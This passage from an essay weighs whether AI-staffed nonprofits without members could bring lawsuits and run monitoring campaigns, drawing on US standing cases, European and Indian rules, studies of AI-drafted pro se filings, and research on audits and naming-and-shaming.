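The Court did not overrule *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982). In that case, it had let a fair housing group sue a landlord who lied about vacant apartments, because the lies directly interfered with the group's housing counselling service. An AI-staffed organization that ran a helpline for benefits applicants might have a similar claim if the agency deliberately gave the helpline false information. But the justices described *Havens* as an unusual case and declined to extend it.

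An organization can also sue over a right of its own. Under the federal Freedom of Information Act, anyone who requests records and does not get them has suffered an injury, and corporations can make requests. A nonprofit with AI staff, a human board and a lawyer could sue for the records even if it had no members. It could also sue over a broken contract or a tax bill. These cases protect the organization and may produce valuable information, but most violations of other people's rights do not give it a claim of its own.

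### Doubts about associational standing

Justice Clarence Thomas joined the *Alliance* decision and added that the Court should reconsider whether associational standing is constitutional. He questioned how an uninjured association can satisfy the injury requirement and how a court can design a remedy for injured people who are not parties to the case.

Morley and Hessick make the fullest argument for abandoning the doctrine or at least seriously changing it. An association can litigate a member's claim without the member's knowledge, whereas class actions, the usual way to sue for many people at once, need a judge's approval and carry safeguards. All the association's members may benefit if it wins, but it is unclear whether a loss stops them from suing again. Large companies also use trade groups to sue without becoming parties. Morley and Hessick quote the law professor Heather Elliott's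 worry that an association with broad purposes could become "a roving enforcer of the law". AI agents make that worry more realistic, since they could look for violations in every field at once.

The Supreme Court defended the doctrine in *United Auto Workers v. Brock* (1986), when the government asked it to make unions use class actions instead. The Court said that an association brings expertise and money that individual plaintiffs lack, and that people often join one so that it can defend their interests. An association can also protect members who would be in danger if they sued by name. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Court let the NAACP resist an order to disclose its membership list, because members would have had to identify themselves to assert their right to anonymity.

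Morley and Hessick answer that individuals can sue anonymously where necessary, and that groups can still supply lawyers, money and experts. But judges decide whether to allow anonymity, so it is weaker protection than never appearing in the case. The point about expertise applies well to an AI-staffed organization, but the argument from voluntary membership does not help one that has just recruited its only member and gives that member no say. If the Court tightened the doctrine without abolishing it, such a group would probably lose standing before a union did.

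Members have also become more important to what an association can win in court. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court limited federal judges' power to block a policy for everyone and tied court orders more closely to the plaintiffs' own injuries. An association that sues for one person may therefore win an order that helps only that person, unless it can bring a class action or the court cannot help that person without also helping others.

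### Courts with other rules

The European Court of Human Rights took a different approach to climate cases in *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v. Switzerland* (2024). An association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women argued that weak climate policy endangered their health. The court rejected the complaints of four individual women because they had not shown that climate change affected them severely enough, but it let the association proceed. To bring such a case, an association must be lawfully established, have a purpose that includes defending the relevant rights, and be genuinely qualified and representative. It does not have to show that any individual member could have sued. The court also considers factors such as membership and the transparency of the association's governance, so a human following would still help. This rule applies only to climate cases.

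Dutch law makes it easier for groups without members to sue. By definition, a Dutch foundation cannot have members, but the civil code lets both foundations and associations sue to protect the similar interests of other people. Urgenda, an environmental foundation, used this right to win a 2019 ruling requiring the Dutch state to cut greenhouse gas emissions faster. Since 2020, organizations bringing these collective actions have had to show that they are sufficiently representative and meet rules on governance and funding, although courts can relax some of these requirements in public-interest cases. An AI-staffed foundation would not need an injured member, but it might have to show that the people it claimed to represent supported it.

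India's rules on who can bring public interest litigation are looser still. In *S.P. Gupta v. Union of India* (1981), the Supreme Court said that any member of the public or social action group acting in good faith could sue for people who were too poor or disadvantaged to go to court themselves. Judges have even treated letters as petitions. In 2010, the court told judges to check petitioners' credentials before hearing such cases, because the looser rules had attracted publicity seekers and people with private motives. Thousands of well-drafted petitions from AI agents would give judges a strong reason to check more strictly.

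### A challenge to police cameras

Suppose an American city's police use cameras to record the licence plate of every passing car and keep the records for a month. An AI-staffed nonprofit believes this violates the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. Its agents have mapped the cameras, obtained the city's contract with the supplier and drafted a complaint. The nonprofit owns no car and has no members.

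| What a federal court requires | What the nonprofit has | Least human help that would be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Legal existence | Incorporation papers that its agents drafted | As few directors as its state allows |
| A licensed representative | A draft complaint | One lawyer admitted to that court, who checks and signs it |
| A concrete injury | A map of the cameras | One driver who regularly passes them |

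The simplest solution is for the driver to sue and for the nonprofit to supply the research and pay the lawyer. In 2024, the Institute for Justice, a public interest law firm, represented two drivers in a similar case challenging the licence-plate cameras in Norfolk, Virginia. This approach would still work even if the Supreme Court abolished associational standing. However, the driver would control the case and could settle or drop it against the nonprofit's wishes.

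If the nonprofit wants to be the plaintiff, the driver should join before it files, agree to the suit and give a sworn statement about driving past the cameras. Letting the driver vote for the board would make the membership harder to challenge. One person could be the director, the lawyer and the driver, but ethics rules generally keep a lawyer from arguing a trial in which they are likely to be a necessary witness. Relying on one driver is risky because the case may end if that person moves away, so a careful lawyer would look for several.

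Secret surveillance is harder to challenge because the plaintiff may be unable to prove any injury. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that lawyers, journalists and human rights groups lacked standing because their fear that the government was intercepting their communications with people abroad was too speculative. They also could not create standing by paying for precautions. After Edward Snowden leaked an order for Verizon's call records, the ACLU could sue as a Verizon customer, and in 2015 a federal appeals court held that the bulk collection was unlawful. An AI-staffed organization with a phone account could in principle do the same without any members, but it would need similar proof that the government had collected its records.

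In Europe, an AI-staffed organization might not need to prove that it was personally affected. The European Court of Human Rights let Centrum för rättvisa, a Swedish public-interest law foundation, challenge Sweden's bulk interception of communications without showing that the state had intercepted its messages. The court ruled in the foundation's favour in 2021.

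## Lawsuits as pressure

A lawsuit can make violating a right expensive even before anyone wins. The defendant pays lawyers and loses staff time while the case runs, and if it loses, it may also have to pay damages or change how it operates. AI agents can do much of the plaintiff's work at every stage, but judges still have limited time, and someone other than the agents has to enforce the result.

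In Australia, a class action over an automated system known as Robodebt ended in a settlement in which the government agreed to repay more than A$751 million and withdraw over A$1 billion in debt notices. The government had used the system to identify supposed overpayments of welfare benefits and demand the money back. Tribunal decisions, press coverage, and reports by an ombudsman and a Senate committee had all failed to stop it, according to Fraser and Stardust (2025), in *Retrofitters, pragmatists and activists*. The settlement set no binding precedent, though. Almost all of the 20 Australian lawyers, advocates and scholars Fraser and Stardust interviewed saw some role for such suits, but several preferred other methods, and one called litigation "the last stop".

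### Drafting and filing

AI saves plaintiffs the most on drafting. Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager, approached about 80 lawyers and legal organizations about suing four universities that had rejected his son, but found nobody to take the cases. Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* reports that he and his son drafted the complaints with AI in early 2025 and later defeated part of a motion to dismiss one of them.

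Many other people seem to be doing the same. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examines records of more than 4.5 million federal civil cases from fiscal years 2005 to 2026, excluding prisoners' cases. The share of pro se cases, in which at least one party has no lawyer, stayed near 11 percent until 2022 and reached 16.8 percent in 2025. The number of pro se cases rose from an average of about 23,200 a year to 41,490. Nearly all the growth came from plaintiffs without lawyers, and the number of cases in which both sides had lawyers did not fall.

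If easier drafting explains the rise in the pro se share, the rise should be largest where writing the complaint is most of the work of bringing a case. Shah and Levy found this pattern in the pro se share, which rose sharply in a group of case types that includes civil rights, foreclosure and employment discrimination, and barely moved in a group that includes patents and product liability. The growth was also spread across the country, which makes a local cause unlikely.

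They then ran an AI-text detector on 1,600 complaints, 200 for each year from 2019 to 2026. It flagged one of the 800 complaints filed before 2023 and 18 percent of those from early 2026. The sample includes complaints written by lawyers, so it doesn't show how many pro se plaintiffs use AI. State courts may have more AI-drafted suits. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* describes a Stanford study that found signs of AI writing in over a third of this year's civil suits in two California counties, not counting debt collection cases.

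*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found a similar result in about 2.8 million federal filings. Plaintiffs without lawyers brought 11.3 percent of cases before ChatGPT's release and 16.9 percent afterwards, and their share reached 22.3 percent in the last quarter of fiscal 2025.

Both studies are descriptive, so neither can show that AI caused the increase. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* points to rising household debt and reduced enforcement by federal agencies, either of which could push people to sue on their own. It also questions the detector's accuracy, because the benchmark Shah and Levy cite did not include legal text. The detector flagged only one of 800 older complaints, which partly answers this objection by suggesting that false alarms are rare in legal documents. That result does not show how many AI-written complaints the detector missed,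 or whether the plaintiffs would have sued without AI.

The studies also concern individuals, not organizations. An AI-staffed organization would need a lawyer, who would probably reject many of the claims that people now file alone. AI also does not lower filing fees. At the federal fee of $405, a thousand separate suits would cost $405,000 to file.

### Screening

Defendants often respond to a complaint by asking the judge to dismiss it. In federal court, the judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they support a plausible legal claim. An AI agent can write a reply to a motion to dismiss in minutes, but it cannot supply facts that the plaintiff does not have.

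Shah and Levy found little change in how pro se cases end. Among those that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60 percent before AI and 63 percent after. Settlements rose from about 20 to 23 percent, outright losses fell from 19 to 13 percent, and plaintiffs and defendants without lawyers still won less than 1 percent. Georgetown Law sees the rise in settlements and the drop in losses as a possible improvement. That is a fair reading, but the data do not include what anyone received in a settlement, so a $500 payment to end a nuisance suit counts the same as a real concession.

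Cohen-Sasson scored 12,842 pro se complaints on three features common in AI prose: even sentence lengths, certain characteristic words and a varied vocabulary. Among complaints written without a court's standard form, those flagged by this score cited more law, but judges dismissed 61.1 percent of them, compared with 53.6 percent of the others. The flagged cases were also more likely to end before the defendant had answered. Plaintiffs won 6.4 percent of judgments in the flagged group and 8.4 percent in the other, a difference too small to mean much in a sample of this size. Many recent cases are still pending, so these figures could change.

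He suggests several explanations. AI may add citations without adding the specific facts that judges look for. It may also lead people to file weaker cases, because the effort of writing a complaint used to deter them, and chatbots tend to agree with their users. An organization could avoid some of these problems by choosing its cases carefully and telling its agents to look for reasons not to sue.

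Plaintiffs without lawyers rarely won before AI either. They won about 4 percent of federal cases from 1998 to 2017 that ended in judgment for one side, again leaving out prisoners' cases. When both sides had lawyers, plaintiffs won about 51 percent. Part of the gap exists because lawyers who get paid only if they win turn down weak cases.

The surviving cases are taking more of the courts' time. By the second quarter of 2025, pro se cases were producing 158 percent more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI. Docket entries record motions, replies, orders and other events. Most of the increase came from more cases being filed, but entries per case also rose by 38 percent.

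Courts have begun to push back. Some judges require people to disclose whether they used AI, and Florida's Supreme Court now makes lawyers and self-represented litigants certify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate (LaGrone, 2026, *Florida Supreme Court adopts new AI courtroom rules amid rampant misuse*). US judges fined at least 24 self-represented litigants over their use of AI between mid-2023 and March 2026, according to a database cited in *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026). But New York's state judges have not imposed large fines on non-lawyers for fake citations, according to *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (Bloomberg Law, 2026).

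Limits on filing are a greater threat to a campaign that relies on volume. After a disbarred lawyer filed more than 70 documents, many of them written with AI, a Florida appeals court told the clerk in November 2026 to reject anything further from him unless a lawyer in good standing had signed it (Hill, 2026, *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says*). Having a lawyer does not guarantee that a court will be patient, either. *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad* (Wilkins, 2026) describes another Florida panel that rebuked a family lawyer for using AI to produce "frivolous, scattershot arguments".

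### Discovery

If a case survives, it moves to discovery, when each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. AI agents can search millions of pages and suggest questions. But the defendant holds most of the documents, judges decide what it must hand over, and lawyers have to question the witnesses.

The organization may also have to disclose its own records. Bloomberg Law's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* describes two federal rulings from February 2026 with different outcomes. A New York judge refused to protect a defendant's exchanges with the chatbot Claude about his case, partly because the defendant's lawyer had not directed him to use it. A Michigan judge protected the ChatGPT records of a woman who was representing herself. AI agents often keep detailed logs, so an opponent could request a nearly complete record of how the organization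 planned its campaign. Having a lawyer direct the work from the start would reduce the risk but take more of the lawyer's time.

Discovery is expensive for defendants too, which is one reason they settle. An employment lawyer told Strom that suits by AI-assisted pro se plaintiffs cost 10 to 15 percent more to defend than typical claims, because the plaintiffs demand larger settlements, file more motions and fight harder over discovery. Another defence lawyer received replies to her filings within an hour. These are impressions from lawyers who are paid for the extra work, but they are consistent with the growth in docket entries.

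### The cost of a thousand lawsuits

Suppose an organization supports N similar lawsuits against one target. A rough formula for the total cost it imposes is:

**N × (d + p × k × R)**

In the formula, d is the cost of defending one suit, p is the chance that the plaintiff wins an order, k is the chance that the target obeys it, and R is the cost of the remedy. All the figures in the table are invented. Except in the last row, there are 1,000 suits, a full defence costs $20,000, the plaintiff has a 4 percent chance of winning, and a remedy costs $500,000. The chance of obedience is 90 percent unless the row lists a different figure.

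| What happens | Calculation | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Every suit runs its course | 1,000 × ($20,000 + 0.04 × 0.9 × $500,000) | $38 million |
| Courts dismiss 900 at random, at $2,000 each | 900 × $2,000 + 100 × $38,000 | $5.6 million |
| Courts dismiss 900 but keep all 40 winners | 900 × $2,000 + 100 × $20,000 + 40 × 0.9 × $500,000 | $21.8 million |
| The target ignores every order | 1,000 × $20,000 | $20 million |
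| One large case with a 50 percent chance and an $80 million remedy | $2 million + 0.5 × 0.9 × $80 million | $38 million |

Early dismissal hurts the campaign most when judges throw out good claims along with bad ones. If judges can recognize the good claims, most of the pressure remains, and the plaintiffs gained little by filing the other 900. The single case in the last row produces the same total as the first row, but it needs a much stronger claim and a remedy that covers many people. That usually means a class action or a lawful plaintiff whose victory changes a general practice.

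A 4 percent chance of winning is probably too high for mass filing. The historical figure counts only cases that ended in a judgment for one side, and most cases end without one. With a 1 percent chance, the first total falls to $24.5 million, most of it defence costs. Settlements would also change the figures, since a defendant may pay to avoid both legal bills and the risk of losing.

The burden of a lawsuit also has to outweigh what the target gains from the violation, and it has to fall on someone who can end the violation. A Treasury fund pays most money judgments against US federal agencies, so an agency can lose a case without losing any of its budget. The agency's head may worry more about an order that requires staff to reopen thousands of files than about damages.

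An organization cannot openly sue to run up an opponent's defence costs. Federal rules forbid filings meant to harass an opponent or needlessly increase the cost of litigation, and judges can penalize the lawyer who signs them. Strom describes a man who sued the internet registry ICANN and the company Verisign over single-character web addresses. He said he was training five other people to use AI to sue the defence lawyers' clients, and at least two more plaintiffs did sue Verisign. The judge found that the man had litigated in bad faith and ordered him to pay more than $66,000 of the other side's legal fees. The defence had asked for over $210,000, so the defendants may still have borne most of the cost.

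### Choosing cases and paying for them

In a 1974 essay, *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, the legal scholar Marc Galanter divided litigants into "one-shotters", who rarely go to court, and "repeat players", such as insurers and government agencies, who go often. Repeat players learn from each case and know the court's staff. They can settle cases that might set a bad precedent for them and fight those that might set a good one. A person with a single claim normally has to focus on winning it, whatever the effect on the law.

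AI agents could give an organization some of these advantages quickly. They could compare thousands of earlier rulings, identify which arguments a judge accepts, and apply what they learned in one case to the next. Pursuing long-term goals would be harder, because the person with standing can still accept a settlement and end a case that the organization hoped would set a precedent. Galanter thought people with few resources could gain most by organizing into groups that act together over time. Members of such a group may accept a worse result for themselves because they expect to benefit from a better rule.

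In *The Rights Revolution* (1998), the political scientist Charles Epp compared the United States, Canada, Britain and India. He found that sustained attention to rights in the highest courts depended on what he called a support structure of advocacy organizations, willing lawyers and sources of money. Judges and constitutional texts explained only part of the growth in rights litigation. India had a bill of rights and some activist judges, but its support structure was weak, and rights cases did not grow as they did in North America.

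AI lowers the cost of research. An advocacy organization that once needed ten researchers may need none, and it can spend the savings on lawyers. It still needs enough money to pay them, and it has to find lawyers willing to take its cases. Zhong's experience shows that some refuse for reasons other than the cost of drafting.

### What courts can change alone

Another political scientist, Gerald Rosenberg, doubted in *The Hollow Hope* (1991) that courts can bring about much social change without help. He argued that judges depend on existing law, seldom stray far from the other branches of government, and have few means of carrying out their decisions. School segregation was his main example. Ten years after *Brown v. Board of Education*, only 1.2 percent of Black children in the former Confederate states attended school with white children. Congress then passed the Civil Rights Act, which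 let the government withhold federal funding from segregated schools, and soon greatly increased that funding. By the 1972–73 school year, the figure was about 91 percent.

The timing strongly suggests that the ruling needed political support to work, though Congress might have acted later or less firmly without it. Rosenberg also accepted that courts can succeed when somebody offers officials incentives to comply or penalizes them for refusing. An AI-staffed organization would therefore need an ally who can do one of these things.

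Michael McCann, in *Rights at Work* (1994), replied that Rosenberg looked for the effects of lawsuits in the wrong place. McCann studied the American campaign for pay equity, which sought to have jobs held mostly by women paid the same as jobs of equal value held mostly by men. In 1983 a public employees' union won a federal judgment against Washington state. An appeals court reversed it in 1985, but the state still agreed to a settlement worth about $100 million. Activists elsewhere used the case to recruit and organize women, explain the grievance and press employers to negotiate by threatening to sue.

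Lawsuits look more useful in McCann's account than in Rosenberg's, but the benefits McCann describes went to unions and women's groups that had people to organize. A memberless organization could win the same ruling but would have nobody to recruit with it. The ruling might still help an unconnected union or tenants' group that hears about it and wants to use it.

### Whether governments obey

Judges can fine or jail people who disobey their orders, but they have no police force of their own. The US marshals who enforce federal court orders belong to the Justice Department, part of the executive branch. Plaintiffs who win a judgment against a company can usually collect by seizing its assets, but they have fewer options against a government that refuses to act.

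Disputes under the second Trump administration have repeatedly tested whether the government obeys court rulings. In July 2025 the Washington Post counted 165 lawsuits in which judges had ruled against the administration, and found that officials faced accusations of defying the ruling in about a third of them. Some accusations may be wrong and some violations may have escaped notice, so the count is only a rough measure of how often the government obeys.

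Three cases about wrongly deported men show how hard it is to isolate the effect of political support. The government sent Kilmar Abrego Garcia to El Salvador in March 2025 despite an order barring his removal there. The Supreme Court backed a judge who had told officials to facilitate his release. Officials resisted for weeks while his union, a senator and protesters campaigned for him, then brought him back in June to face criminal charges. A Guatemalan man known in court as O.C.G. had much less public support, yet the government flew him back from Central America less than two weeks after a judge ordered it to help him return. A young Venezuelan also won an order for his return, but El Salvador sent him to Venezuela in a prisoner exchange.

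Public support was therefore not always necessary. The countries involved and the government's stake in each case may have mattered more. The government had little to gain from keeping O.C.G. away, but its treatment of the men in El Salvador was part of a policy it was publicly defending.

A dispute over foreign aid is closer to the situation of a staff-run organization. In February 2025 two nonprofits that received US grants, one of them an AIDS advocacy group, won an order against a freeze on payments. When the money did not arrive, they went back to the judge, who set a deadline for paying for completed work. The Supreme Court voted 5 to 4 not to block the judge's order, and the government began clearing the backlog. But in September the Court let the administration withhold about $4 billion in other aid. Without a mass membership, the groups recovered money for work already done, but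 they could not save the programme.

In January 2026, Patrick Schiltz, the chief judge of Minnesota's federal court, listed 96 orders that the immigration agency ICE had violated in 74 cases, most of them brought by people in detention. He ordered the agency's acting director to appear in person to explain one violation, then cancelled the hearing after ICE released the man in that case. Threatening a senior official with personal consequences worked there, but a judge cannot do it in hundreds of cases at once. Appeals judges in Washington had also twice halted another judge's criminal contempt inquiry by the end of 2025.

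These disputes are with a national government over its central policies, so a city, a company or our benefits agency is probably more likely to obey a court order. AI agents can check every day whether the agency has complied and draft a motion when it has not. The judge still has to decide how strongly to enforce the order, and the agency can delay for a long time if its governor approves.

### When both sides have AI

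Defendants can use the same tools. Shah and Levy found that docket entries also rose in cases where both sides had lawyers, by 23 percent per case, and they warn of an arms race that uses up judges' time without resolving more disputes. If AI halved the cost of defending each suit, the $38 million campaign would cost its target $28 million, because the part that depends on winning and enforcement would stay the same.

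Shah and Levy also worry that federal agencies cannot expand their legal staff fast enough to answer AI-drafted suits, including appeals over benefits. Cohen-Sasson's figures give reason for caution about this, because the share of plaintiffs without lawyers fell by 2.3 percentage points in Social Security cases and 3.7 points in immigration cases, though it rose by 7.4 points in civil rights cases. Courts can also automate some of their clerical work. In Palm Beach County, Florida, software processes 42 percent of filings without human review, according to the South Dakota Unified Judicial System, but people still decide the cases.

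AI may help poorer parties most where they previously could not respond at all. A company could once exhaust an opponent who had no lawyer by filing one motion after another, but with AI the opponent can now answer each one the same day. Richer parties, however, can afford better tools and lawyers to check the output, and Georgetown Law notes that debt collectors, who often win because the other side never responds, are using AI to file in bulk. The people who have gained so far may not be the poorest. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of pro se cases with a fee waiver, which courts grant to people who cannot afford the filing fee, fell from 42.3 to 35.9 percent after ChatGPT's release.

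Los Angeles may provide evidence from cases where the poorer side is the defendant. Stanford University (2026) describes planned pilots with the county's Superior Court in which AI will check eviction cases for errors and the court will refer tenants without lawyers to legal help. Because the court will run the checks, tenants may benefit even if neither they nor an advocacy group can match the landlord's lawyers.

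## Monitoring and publicity

Most violations never reach a judge, so advocacy groups also try to get violators punished in other ways by exposing what they did. For this to work, someone has to detect, verify and publish the violation. An audience then has to believe the finding, and someone able to punish the violator has to do so.

AI agents can do most of the work in the first three steps. The group in the benefits example can read every decision the agency publishes, while a small human staff might read one in fifty. Suppose, with invented figures, that each unexplained refusal used to have a 5 percent chance of being exposed, and that one exposed refusal in a hundred led to any penalty. The agency then had a 0.05 percent chance of being penalized for each unexplained refusal. If the agents raise the chance of exposure to 90 percent, the chance of a penalty rises to 0.9 percent, which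 is 18 times higher but still low enough for the director to ignore safely. A flood of reports could even make penalties less likely, because reporters and ombudsmen have limited time.

Verification is difficult when violations are rare. Suppose the agency issues 10,000 decisions in a month and 100 of them lack reasons. Agents that catch 95 of the 100 but wrongly flag 2 percent of the proper decisions would make 293 accusations, 198 of them false. The director could truthfully tell reporters that two-thirds of the complaints were wrong. Checking each flagged decision again would remove many of the errors, but this must be done before publication.

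### Methane alerts that companies can ignore

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) runs an alert system like one an AI-staffed monitor might build. It uses satellites, AI and human experts to find very large leaks of methane, a powerful greenhouse gas, and then notifies the governments and companies responsible. Recipients have no obligation to UNEP to reply.

UNEP's alerts about leaks rarely get a response. According to Down To Earth's *Plug the leaks* (2025), the response rate rose from 1 to 12 percent in the year to October 2025, by which time UNEP had sent over 3,500 alerts to 33 countries. By June 2026 the total had passed 5,000, and UNEP (2026) put the rate at 13 percent. A response means only that someone investigated and sent information back. According to New Energy World, the rate covers a rolling 12 months and counts leaking sites, not individual alerts.

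Some alerts have nonetheless led to large cuts in emissions. By November 2026 UNEP had confirmed action on 46 major methane sources in 13 countries, according to Sustainability Online's *Action to address methane emissions continues to accelerate* (2026). One alert led to the repair of a decades-old leak in Algeria, with a near-term climate benefit equal to taking half a million cars off the road each year. But UNEP says operators can often fix leaks at little or no cost, which makes them a favourable case. Alerts about violations of a right that is expensive to respect would probably get fewer replies.

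Response rates also vary by country. Ten countries respond to at least 80 percent of alerts, while the United States responds to 2 percent, according to *Big Oil's Big Methane Is Still a Big Problem*, an article by the campaign group Earthworks that cites UNEP. All of them receive alerts from the same system, so the difference must lie mostly with the recipients. An unknown organization would probably do worse than UNEP, which has relationships with governments and the authority of the United Nations.

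A 2024 US rule let certified third parties report very large methane leaks to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and operators then had to investigate. Reuters' *US will rescind policy targeting oil and gas industry methane leaks* (2026) reports that the Trump administration delayed the programme. The agency proposed abolishing it in October 2026. EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) cites legal concerns and says operators already have other ways to find leaks. A monitor can gain leverage from such a rule, but it needs political allies to keep the rule in place.

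### Deforestation alerts and the people who act on them

Satellite alerts about deforestation offer a better comparison, because researchers have studied what happens when different people receive them. Slough, Kopas and Urpelainen (2021) ran an experiment in 76 Indigenous communities in the Peruvian Amazon, reported in *Satellite-based deforestation alerts with training and incentives for patrolling facilitate community monitoring*. They chose 39 communities by public lottery for a monitoring programme. Each of the 39 picked three monitors, who received training, a smartphone mapping app and monthly satellite alerts. The programme paid the monitors to visit the sites and report back, and the community then decided whether to confront the loggers or settlers itself or call in the state.

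In the first year, communities assigned to the programme lost an estimated 8.4 fewer hectares of tree cover on average than the control group, a reduction of about half. In the second year the difference shrank to 3.3 hectares. Both estimates are imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for the first year runs from a reduction of 19.4 hectares to an increase of 2.6, so the programme may have had no effect. The estimated benefit was largest in the communities facing the greatest threat, at 22 hectares, but the confidence interval for that estimate also includes zero.

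The experiment tested the alerts, training and pay as one package, so it cannot show how much the alerts contributed. It does suggest that paid monitoring replaced voluntary effort. Slough and colleagues expected the programme to encourage collective action, but people in the treated communities became less willing to take part in or contribute to it. They left patrolling to the paid monitors, whom they saw as new authorities over the forest. An AI-staffed organization with money could also hire monitors without having members. The monitors, however, were local people chosen by their communities. Even so, the programme's staff could not safely reach two of the 39 communities because of illegal activity nearby.

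Rainforest Foundation US, which ran the programme, says a companion study of six countries found that community monitoring reduced overuse of natural resources. Alerts without such a programme have a mixed record. *The impact of near-real-time deforestation alerts across the tropics* (Moffette et al., 2021), a study of 22 countries, found that subscriptions to a free alert service reduced the probability of deforestation by 18 percent in Africa but had no effect on other continents.

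Brazil sends satellite alerts of forest clearing to environmental police, who can fine people and seize equipment. *DETER-ing Deforestation in the Amazon* (Assunção, Gandour and Rocha, 2023) used cloud cover to estimate the effect of this enforcement. Clouds hide some clearings from the satellite, so cloudier places got fewer police visits for reasons unrelated to how much illegal logging went on there. The study found that enforcement substantially reduced deforestation. This did not require an advocacy group to mobilize anybody, but it did require a government that wanted the law enforced.

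### Official audits and village meetings

The strongest evidence against the idea that monitoring always needs members comes from an experiment in Indonesia. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied 608 villages that were about to build roads with government money. Some villages, chosen at random, learned before construction began that the central government's audit agency would definitely audit their project, when the usual chance was about 4 percent. To strengthen monitoring by residents in other villages, his team distributed hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials explained their spending, and in some villages added anonymous comment forms.

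To measure theft, engineers dug samples from the finished roads and estimated what each road had really cost. In villages without the promised audit, 27.7 percent of reported spending on the main road items was missing, compared with 19.2 percent in audited villages. If audits had no effect, a difference this large would turn up by chance about 6 percent of the time. One alternative calculation put the reduction at 4.8 percentage points. The invitations raised attendance by about 40 percent, but neither they nor the forms measurably reduced missing spending overall.

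Residents monitored better where they had a personal stake. The invitations reduced missing wages, which workers had a reason to check, but not missing sand and gravel, which accounted for most of the money. The comment forms also helped when the team distributed them through schools, so that village officials could not steer them to their supporters. An invitation to a meeting is a weak form of organization, so the experiment does not show that a union or a standing residents' association would have failed.

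The auditors succeeded without any such association, but they had powers that an advocacy group lacks. They could demand the accounts and inspect the site. They read their findings out at an open village meeting, and the findings could in theory lead to prosecution, though this was rare. The audits seem to have worked best where a village head faced re-election within two years. Olken estimates that missing spending in those villages fell to about 6 percent. Part of the penalty came from residents, even though they did not have to do the auditing.

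Auditors reported a problem in 90 percent of the villages, but most were missing receipts or improper tendering, which seldom proved theft. AI agents would be good at finding such gaps in paperwork but would have the same difficulty proving a crime. Some officials may also have switched to favoritism in hiring, which the auditors did not check. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road. An agency that knows exactly what a monitor counts can also adapt to it, as our benefits agency could by adding a standard sentence to every refusal and presenting it as the reason.

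The experiment suggests that an AI-staffed organization without members could still supply evidence to an official body that already has the power and duty to act. An ombudsman who receives ten well-documented cases can demand the agency's files. The organization's influence then depends on the ombudsman's independence and budget.

### Naming and shaming governments

Human rights groups often publicize abuses by governments that they cannot vote out or take to court. In *Shaming and Blaming*, Murdie and Davis tested whether this works, using data on about 130 countries from 1992 to 2004. They compared public criticism by more than 400 human rights organizations, as reported by Reuters, with each government's later record on physical abuses such as torture and political killings.

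Criticism was associated with improvement only when the country had many human rights organizations of its own, or when foreign governments, international bodies or prominent individuals joined in. In their own summary, *Shaming and blaming* (OpenGlobalRights), Murdie and Davis say that outside pressure mattered more than local organizations and could work even in countries that had none.

This is encouraging for an organization without local members, because a foreign ministry can take their place. But governments often ignore abuses by allies and trading partners. The data also have a limitation similar to that of Chilton and Versteeg's comparisons of rights across countries, because outside governments may apply pressure when they think a regime is already likely to give way, which would make the pressure look more effective than it was. The study also counts staff-run groups as "local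 organizations", so it cannot show whether these organizations' members made the difference.

Criticism can also make things worse. *Sticks and Stones* (Hafner-Burton, 2008) examined 145 countries from 1975 to 2000 and found that governments often reduced some abuses after international criticism but continued or increased others. *International Monitoring and Domestic Accountability* (Schmidt, 2025) argues that states react strategically, adopting some visible measures to signal that they intend to comply. In the UChicago News interview *When does shaming work*, the political scientist Rochelle Terman says that shaming often provokes a backlash and that the result depends on relations between the countries involved.

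*Backlash against human rights shaming* (Snyder, 2019) argues that anger is most likely when cultural outsiders appear to condemn local practices. An AI-staffed organization may be especially easy to portray as an outsider. A minister can dismiss Amnesty International as foreign, but it has members in many countries who can answer in the local language as citizens. An organization without human members would lack this defence unless respected local people repeated its findings.

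### Telling voters what officials did

Elections give ordinary people a way to punish officials, so publicity should matter most when it reaches voters. Ferraz and Finan (2008), in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, found good evidence of this in Brazil. In 2003 the federal government began auditing how municipalities chosen by lottery spent federal money, and publishing the results. Because the order was random, Ferraz and Finan could compare mayors whose audits came out before the 2004 elections with equally corrupt mayors whose audits came out afterwards.

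Where auditors reported two serious violations, publishing them before the election reduced the mayor's chance of re-election by about 7 percentage points. The reduction was about 11 points in places with a local radio station. The auditors had no members either, but they had official authority, a broadcaster to carry the news and voters who could act on it within months.

Later work suggests that audits deter corruption through more than the threat of losing votes. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, found that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8 percent and made legal action against the municipality's officials more likely. They attribute most of the reduction to fear of legal and other non-electoral consequences.

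Researchers and civic groups that tried to inform voters directly usually had no effect on votes or turnout. In the Metaketa I project, independent teams ran coordinated randomized trials in countries including Benin, Brazil, Mexico and Uganda, using leaflets, text messages or videos to tell voters shortly before elections how their politicians had performed. Dunning and colleagues combined the results in *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (2019) and found no overall effect on either outcome, whether the news was better or worse than voters had expected. The teams had registered this analysis before seeing the data, so they could not pick out favourable results afterwards.

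The Brazilian trial shows that people's behaviour can differ greatly from their stated opinions. In *Norms versus Action* (Boas, Hidalgo and Melo, 2019), survey respondents said they would punish a hypothetical mayor at the polls if state auditors had rejected his accounts. The researchers then told real voters that auditors had rejected their own mayor's accounts, and found no effect on how they voted. Voters may have cared more about loyalty to a party or family and about more pressing local problems.

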